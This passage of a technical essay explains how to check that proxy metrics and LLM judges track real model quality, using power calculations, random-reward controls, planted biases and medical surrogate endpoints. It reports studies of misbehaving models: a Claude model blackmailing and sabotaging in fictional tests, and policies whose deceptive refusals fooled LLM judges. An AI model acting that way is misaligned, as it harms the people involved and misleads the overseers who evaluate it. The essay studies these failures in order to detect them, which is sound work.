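n = [1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.45 × 0.55)]² / (0.50 − 0.45)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The numerator is (0.980 + 0.419)², or 1.957, and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 783.

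The next table gives the chance of detecting a 45% win rate in smaller studies and the win rate each study has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Comparisons | Chance of detecting a 45% win rate | Win rate detectable with 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 31% |
| 100 | 17% | 36% |
| 200 | 29% | 40% |
| 400 | 52% | 43% |
| 783 | 80% | 45% |

With 200 comparisons, a developer would miss the fall to 45% about seven times out of ten. An observed win rate of 47% in such a study would have a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 54%, so it would be consistent with a fall to 45% even though it doesn't differ significantly from 50%. Fifty comparisons can reliably detect only a very large drop.

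The 783 comparisons should come from different prompts. Asking three people about the same pair makes that verdict more reliable, but the two extra judgments don't count as two more comparisons. If raters call a fifth of the pairs ties and the developer leaves those out, the study needs about 980 pairs. At the crowdworker price that Dubois and colleagues estimated, 783 comparisons cost about $235, which is little compared with the cost of most training runs. Medical experts or professional translators cost far more.

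Even a study of this size can't measure rare harms. If optimization causes a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, the raters will probably see one or none.

### A stopping rule written in advance

The developer should decide before the trial how to choose a checkpoint and what result would rule the proxy out. Otherwise they may be tempted to report the best checkpoint's trusted score, which luck inflates as it does the best of many Arena submissions. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. With five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%.

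A reasonable rule might have two parts:

- Keep the last checkpoint before the held-out evaluator's score falls twice in a row.
- Have people compare that checkpoint with the original model on new prompts, and adopt the proxy only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the win rate lies above 45%.

The second part requires evidence in the proxy's favor, so a tiny study usually fails. If the rule rejected a proxy only after a significant fall, a developer could pass almost any proxy by running a tiny study. If the optimized model is exactly as good as the original, about 785 comparisons give it an 80% chance of passing. If its true win rate is 55%, about 195 comparisons give it the same chance, so a proxy that clearly works can pass with a much smaller study.

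If a proxy passes the trial, that is evidence only about the policy, optimization method and optimization strength used in it. A developer with a long record of past changes can pool them to get broader evidence.

### Tests unlike the training data

A policy can improve on cases that resemble its training data without improving more generally. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found this at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime in fictional test scenarios.

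They first generated many similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehavior on the test from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on such scenarios didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. A developer with only the original test would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

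Kutasov and colleagues then tried quite different training data. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant itself has no temptation to resist. About 3 million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as roughly 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall misbehavior score in the audit.

The unfamiliar format wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19%. In the main experiments, they trained the model to imitate good answers, without a reward, but they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

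A proxy trial therefore needs at least one test that differs from the training prompts in both format and situation. The test must still measure something that a real improvement would change, unlike the MMLU test that Singh and colleagues gave their models trained on Arena data. Kutasov and colleagues' audit is more relevant to its goal, but it is automated and can't rule out misbehavior in situations it doesn't include.

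### Random rewards as a control

Even a real rise in the trusted score doesn't prove that the proxy caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with several rewards that should have taught it little or nothing. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of math problems on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

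| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced a gain of 21.4 points. A developer whose new reward produced a 25-point gain would probably have been delighted, but only 3.6 of those points would be evidence for the new reward. Even rewarding correct answers added only 7.7 points to what random rewards achieved.

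Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how much one training update can change the probability of each token. They argue that clipping favors behaviors the model already tends to produce. Here, that behavior was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it, and training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

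More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain if accuracy with and without code stayed the same. With code in every answer, the model would score 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, or about half the gain from the coin flip. Either the answers also became more accurate, or the original score understated what the model could do.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers evidence for the second possibility. It reports that the prompt format lowered the base model's starting score, and argues that the model had already seen many of the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation and argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

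Memorized problems can't explain all the gains from random rewards either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo-2, a model from a different family. The gains varied enormously between runs. In one set of 16 runs, a model that started at 13.5% gained an average of 4.5 points, but the best run reached 80%. Mao and colleagues think training can bring out abilities a model already has, even when the reward contains no information about which answers are correct.

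Whichever explanation is right, a random-reward control should use the same model, prompts and number of steps as the real trial, with several runs of each so that the developer can compare averages. Subtracting one average from the other gives only a rough estimate of the proxy's contribution, because a good reward might have brought out the same abilities as the random one.

The trial should also include more than one model family. Shao and colleagues' random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo-2 models, or made them worse. Yet of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Test problems written after the model's training data was collected are also useful. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, correct rewards clearly did best, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

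Another easy control is to prompt the original model better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt. If it doesn't, the training may only have taught it the expected format.

### A deliberately flawed reward

A developer can train on a random reward to test whether the proxy caused an improvement, and on a deliberately flawed reward to test whether the evaluator would detect damage. For the second test, the developer adds a bonus for some useless feature, trains until the policy exploits it, and checks whether the evaluator's score falls.

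Some evaluators fail this test. In one of the planted-bias experiments by Wang and colleagues, a bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 23.7. The score on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the harm. The researchers suspect that its judge also favored self-praise.

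The control is uninformative if the policy never finds the bonus, as happened in two of the eight settings. An evaluator that catches self-praise may still miss a different flaw, such as invented facts.

### Flaws that the proxy and its checker share

This test reveals a drop in quality only if the proxy's score and the checker's score diverge. As with gold models, a flaw that the proxy and the checker share can prevent that. Suppose both metrics weight tone and quality equally, and optimization makes the answers sound more confident, which adds two points for tone but removes one for quality. Both scores then rise by one point while the answers get worse. More comparisons or training runs would measure that rise more precisely, but they wouldn't expose the shared flaw.

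Liu and colleagues' policies learned deceptive refusals that fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, as well as the gold judge. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. After seeing manipulative answers in early tests, the researchers had added a rule against them to the gold judge's instructions, but the rule didn't prevent the deceptive refusals from succeeding.

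GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have done better. However, reading the outputs exposed the deception, and there is good reason to read some when an 8-billion-parameter model suddenly outranks the best models available.

Changing the kind of measurement can also help. When Mahmoud and colleagues took away the rubric, the same three judges reversed their preference and chose the original model. In Tan and colleagues' Icelandic translations, every neural metric missed the Chinese text, but simple metrics that match words and characters detected it. The simple metrics correlate less well with human ratings than the neural ones, so a developer who chose a checker by correlation alone would have left them out.

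Human raters can share the proxy's flaws too, because reward models and many LLM judges learn from human preferences. A fluent, confident answer with a false claim may get a high score from the proxy, the held-out judge and a hurried rater. If accuracy matters, some of the raters need the expertise to recognize false claims and enough time to check them.

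## Correlating changes instead of scores

A developer who has made many changes to models, and scored each model on both metrics before and after, can check whether the changes that raised the proxy also raised the trusted metric. A single trial can't show this pattern. A change-level correlation measures it, using one data point per intervention instead of one per model. An intervention is anything a developer might do to improve a model, such as adding training data or using a new reward.

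### Five models and five changes

Suppose a developer has five models, makes one training change to each and records the effects.

| Model | Proxy score | Trusted score | Change in proxy | Change in trusted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 41 | +6 | −2 |
| B | 50 | 49 | +5 | −1 |
| C | 60 | 61 | +4 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 69 | +2 | +2 |
| E | 80 | 80 | +1 | +1 |

Across the five original models, the two scores correlate at 0.998, which most developers would consider excellent. For the changes, the correlation is strongly negative. On average they raise the proxy by 3.6 points and leave the trusted score where it was. Multiplying each change's deviations from these two averages and adding the products gives −12.0. The squared deviations add up to 17.2 for the proxy and 10 for the trusted metric, so

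r = −12.0 / √(17.2 × 10) = −0.91

A developer who adopted the change with the biggest proxy gain would pick the most harmful of the five.

Repeating the usual validation wouldn't reveal the problem. After the changes, the proxy scores are 46, 55, 64, 72 and 81, the trusted scores are 39, 48, 61, 71 and 81, and the correlation between them is 0.999. The models' scores initially spanned about 40 points, so changes of a few points in either direction barely affect the cross-model correlation.

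### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Statisticians worked out this distinction in medicine. A trial that waits for patients to relapse or die can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and in the late 1980s the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It randomly assigned drugs or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs were able to suppress, so there was little doubt about the drugs' effect on the surrogate.

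Journal Watch gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). About two-thirds of the deaths were due to arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate that correlates positively with that outcome. Training summarizers on ROUGE alone had much the same result. Proving that the surrogate affects the outcome doesn't rule out the paradox, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out, because the treatment may also do harm by another route.

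### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main condition, usually called the Prentice criterion, is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

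In other words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. For a language model, this would mean that answers with the same proxy score are equally good on average, whether they come from the original model or the optimized one.

The following invented case violates the criterion. In the original model, each answer's quality equals its proxy score. The optimized model has learned to open each answer with a compliment, which adds 8 points to the proxy score and nothing to quality, so quality now equals the proxy score minus 8.

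| | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 60 |
| Optimized model | 65 | 57 |

The within-model correlation is exactly 1 for both models, yet optimization raised the proxy by 5 points and lowered quality by 3. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows the same thing with a graph of two straight lines, one for each group of patients. Its title adapts Fleming and DeMets's 1996 warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make".

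A weaker set of conditions is enough to exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists them:

- Patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- Whatever threshold we choose, at least as many treated as untreated patients have a surrogate value above it.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated ones do at least as well as the untreated ones.

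The compliments violate the last condition because the optimized model's answers are 8 points worse at any given proxy score. A developer can check for this by pairing answers with the same proxy score, one from each model, and asking people which is better.

Prentice's own criterion is stricter, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Checking either set of conditions for a new treatment also requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to replace. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in trials of earlier treatments.

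### Patients and trials

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes patient-level association from trial-level association, which are easy to confuse. Patient-level association measures whether patients with a better surrogate value also have a better outcome. Trial-level association measures whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, so each data point is a comparison between treatments. The two can differ widely, as two surrogates in breast cancer show.

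| Surrogate | True outcome | Patient-level association | Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer found at surgery after drug treatment | Survival without relapse | Hazard ratio of 0.44 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Survival without relapse | Overall survival | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

Patients with no cancer left at surgery relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others, so a doctor can use this result to judge a patient's prospects. But across 12 trials with almost 12,000 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no cancer left at surgery predicted almost nothing about its effect on relapse.

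The second surrogate did well on both counts, although its 0.85 comes from only 11 treatment comparisons, after the researchers excluded an outlying trial. It could also save years of waiting, because it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why the two kinds of association can differ. Low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whatever their treatment, just as capable models tend to do well on most benchmarks. A treatment may also affect survival directly, for example through a toxic side effect. And doctors often respond to a poor surrogate result with more aggressive treatment, which can even out survival rates.

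The US Food and Drug Administration accepts an improvement in the first surrogate, the rate of cancer-free surgery, as grounds for accelerated approval of a drug, but it requires evidence of long-term benefit before granting full approval.

### Proxy metrics in online experiments

A technology company may run hundreds of A/B tests, each of which gives a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. This is a much larger supply of interventions than most medical researchers have. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome. They show that

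proxy quality = (correlation between the true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The numerator measures how well the proxy would track the outcome if both were measured perfectly. The denominator grows with measurement noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of users in the test, so the best proxy can depend on the size of the test. For example, one hypothetical metric has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, and in a test of the usual size its noise variance equals the variance of its true effects. Another has a true correlation of only 0.6, but its noise variance in the same test is a tenth of the variance of its true effects.

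| Number of users | Quality of first metric | Quality of second metric |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the usual number | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| The usual number | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Ten times the usual number | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Noise can also make a proxy look better than it is. If random assignment happens to put more of the enthusiastic users in the group with the new feature, both the proxy and the long-term outcome will be higher in that group, even if the feature does nothing. In the tests that Tripuraneni and colleagues analysed, the noise in many candidate proxies correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the outcome.

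They illustrate the problem with simulated data. The true effects have a variance of 0.01 on each metric and a correlation of 0.2. The noise has a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7.

- Covariance of the measured effects: 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.016.
- Variance of the measured effects: 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.
- Correlation of the measured effects: 0.016 / 0.03 = 0.53.

A developer who used the raw data would think the proxy is more than twice as good as it is. To correct this, the developer can estimate the noise from the variation among users within each test. Subtracting that noise leaves a covariance of 0.002 and a variance of 0.01, which give the true correlation of 0.2. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a statistical model that does this for all the tests together. They mention sample splitting as an alternative, which in its simplest form means measuring the proxy on one half of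 the users and the outcome on the other.

Shared noise affects AI developers too. If people and an LLM judge score the same sampled answers, a lucky sample raises both scores. Using different prompts for the two metrics would fix that, but it wouldn't fix a lucky training run, which produces a model that really is better on both metrics, though not because of the change the developer was testing. Only repeated training runs can separate the effect of the change from luck.

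The best proxy in this study, a weighted combination of three metrics, had a quality of 0.30. If effects are normally distributed and average zero, the chance that the proxy and the outcome move in the same direction is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the proxy quality. For this proxy, the chance is about 60%. Even a proxy with a quality of 0.9 would move in the wrong direction 14% of the time, mostly when the effects are small.

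Companies reduce such mistakes by acting mainly on statistically significant results, so it also matters how often a proxy produces one, which is called its sensitivity. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 metrics over more than 300 experiments and found that the more sensitive a metric was, the less its changes tended to correlate with the long-term change in daily active users. The short-term count of daily users had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. Some of that correlation may be shared noise, since the short-term and long-term counts come from the same users.

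Chatbot developers face a similar choice. They can run a small human study, which measures roughly the right thing but detects only large changes, or use an LLM judge, which can detect small changes but measures something slightly different.

Zito and colleagues combined several metrics to balance the two properties, then tested the combined proxy on changes measured in more than 500 experiments from the following six months. It gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-term count. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term count, and never pointed in the opposite direction. In other analyses it did so in less than 1% of experiments.

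### Training methods in AlpacaFarm

Nobody seems to have built a comparable record for language models, but *AlpacaFarm* comes close. Dubois and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to develop training methods with cheap simulated annotators before paying for human labels. To check whether the results would carry over, they ran several methods twice, once with simulated annotators providing the training labels and judging the results, and once with crowdworkers doing both. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when they excluded models they hadn't trained themselves, such as GPT-4.

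We can also use the published win rates to measure changes from the starting model. That model, trained to imitate 10,000 example answers, won 36.7% of comparisons in simulation and 44.3% with people. The table shows how many percentage points other models were above or below it.

| Method | Change in simulation | Change with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1,024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
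| Imitating best-of-n answers | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Imitating 52,000 example answers | +2.5 | −3.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | −0.1 | −6.4 |

These changes correlate at 0.99, but the 52,000-example model looked better than the starting model in simulation and worse to people. A correlation can be this high even if the best-fitting line doesn't pass through the origin. Here, that line predicts that people will see an improvement only if the simulated gain is above about 4 points.

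Medical researchers calculate a similar figure, which Weir and Taylor describe as the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that justifies concluding the treatment also improves the true outcome. A proper threshold here would be higher than 4 points, because it must allow for uncertainty in the line. Each win rate in the table has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and an error in the starting model's win rates would move the threshold without affecting the correlation.

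A bigger problem with using these results to justify optimizing the simulated score is that crowdworkers judged the reinforcement learning model trained on human labels, not the one trained on simulated labels. When Dubois and colleagues showed people the model trained on AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences, it won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the starting model's 44%, despite its 10-point gain in simulation. AlpacaFarm is therefore useful for deciding which method to run on human labels, but the high correlation does not justify deploying a model trained in simulation.

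### Confidence and accuracy on 12 tasks

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, compared changes in a proxy with changes in a trusted metric. A language model can often work out a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. Their proxy is mainly the model's confidence in the answers to those examples, which takes one pass through the model to calculate. They raised the proxy by adjusting the numerical vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, then measured the trusted metric, accuracy on new questions.

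They did this with three models on 12 tasks, such as removing duplicates from a list. Average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B and from 45% to 48% for Gemma 2 2B, and it didn't fall on any task. Tasks with larger confidence gains tended to have larger accuracy gains. This correlation was statistically significant for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen, and a test that combined the three gave p = 0.03.

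One exception for Qwen was a task that asks whether a list contains duplicates. The proxy rose a lot, while accuracy went only from 73% to 75%. Saglam and Kalogerias think the model became more certain that the answer had to be "True" or "False" without getting better at telling which. Leaving out this task and one Qwen already answered perfectly made Qwen's correlation significant too, but this is weak support because the decision to drop the duplicates task depended on its result.

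The researchers conclude that the proxy is a reliable optimization signal. The rise in accuracy supports this better than the correlation does. All 12 data points come from the same intervention applied to different tasks, so they show where this way of raising confidence helps most, but not whether another way, such as training the model to be more confident, would help.

### Few changes, and new ones unlike the old

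Most AI developers will have far fewer changes to compare than Google has A/B tests. With five changes, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.91 in the opening example runs from −0.99 to −0.17. For an observed correlation of 0.6, the interval is about 0.2 to 0.8 with 20 changes and 0.52 to 0.67 with 300.

A confidence interval also holds only if conditions stay the same. Buyse and colleagues give an example from advanced colorectal cancer, where researchers used the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. The trial-level R² was 0.98 in 10 early trials, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.00, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. One likely reason is that doctors by then had more treatments to offer after progression. Zito and colleagues' company refits its proxy every five to six months to allow for such changes.

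The most serious limit is that a new intervention may work differently from the old ones. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* contrasts them with a hormone therapy that also lowers cholesterol but increased heart disease in a randomized trial. Researchers would not have predicted this increase from statin trials, however many they pooled.

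The translation experiments by Fernandes and colleagues contain a similar case. Across their 16 comparisons with beam search, the changes in COMET and in human ratings correlate at 0.62. Leaving out the four that used the COMET-QE reranker raises the correlation to 0.88. A developer who fitted a line to only the other 12 would have expected the reranker to raise ratings by about 0.05 for Russian and 0.04 for French, but ratings fell sharply for both.

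For the same reason, a record of changes that engineers made for other purposes provides little evidence about the effects of training directly on the proxy. The record needs to include past attempts to optimize the proxy about as strongly as the developer plans to.

The same caution applies to failures. The heartbeat trial had studied only people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied its result too broadly, to patients with quite different heart conditions.

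As a further safeguard, Zito and colleagues recommend withholding every feature launched based on the proxy from a small group of users and comparing them with everyone else. An AI developer could do the same by keeping an old model and having people compare it with the current one after a series of changes. If ten changes each lower the win rate by half a percentage point, it would take about 78,000 human comparisons to detect one of them but about 800 to detect their combined effect.
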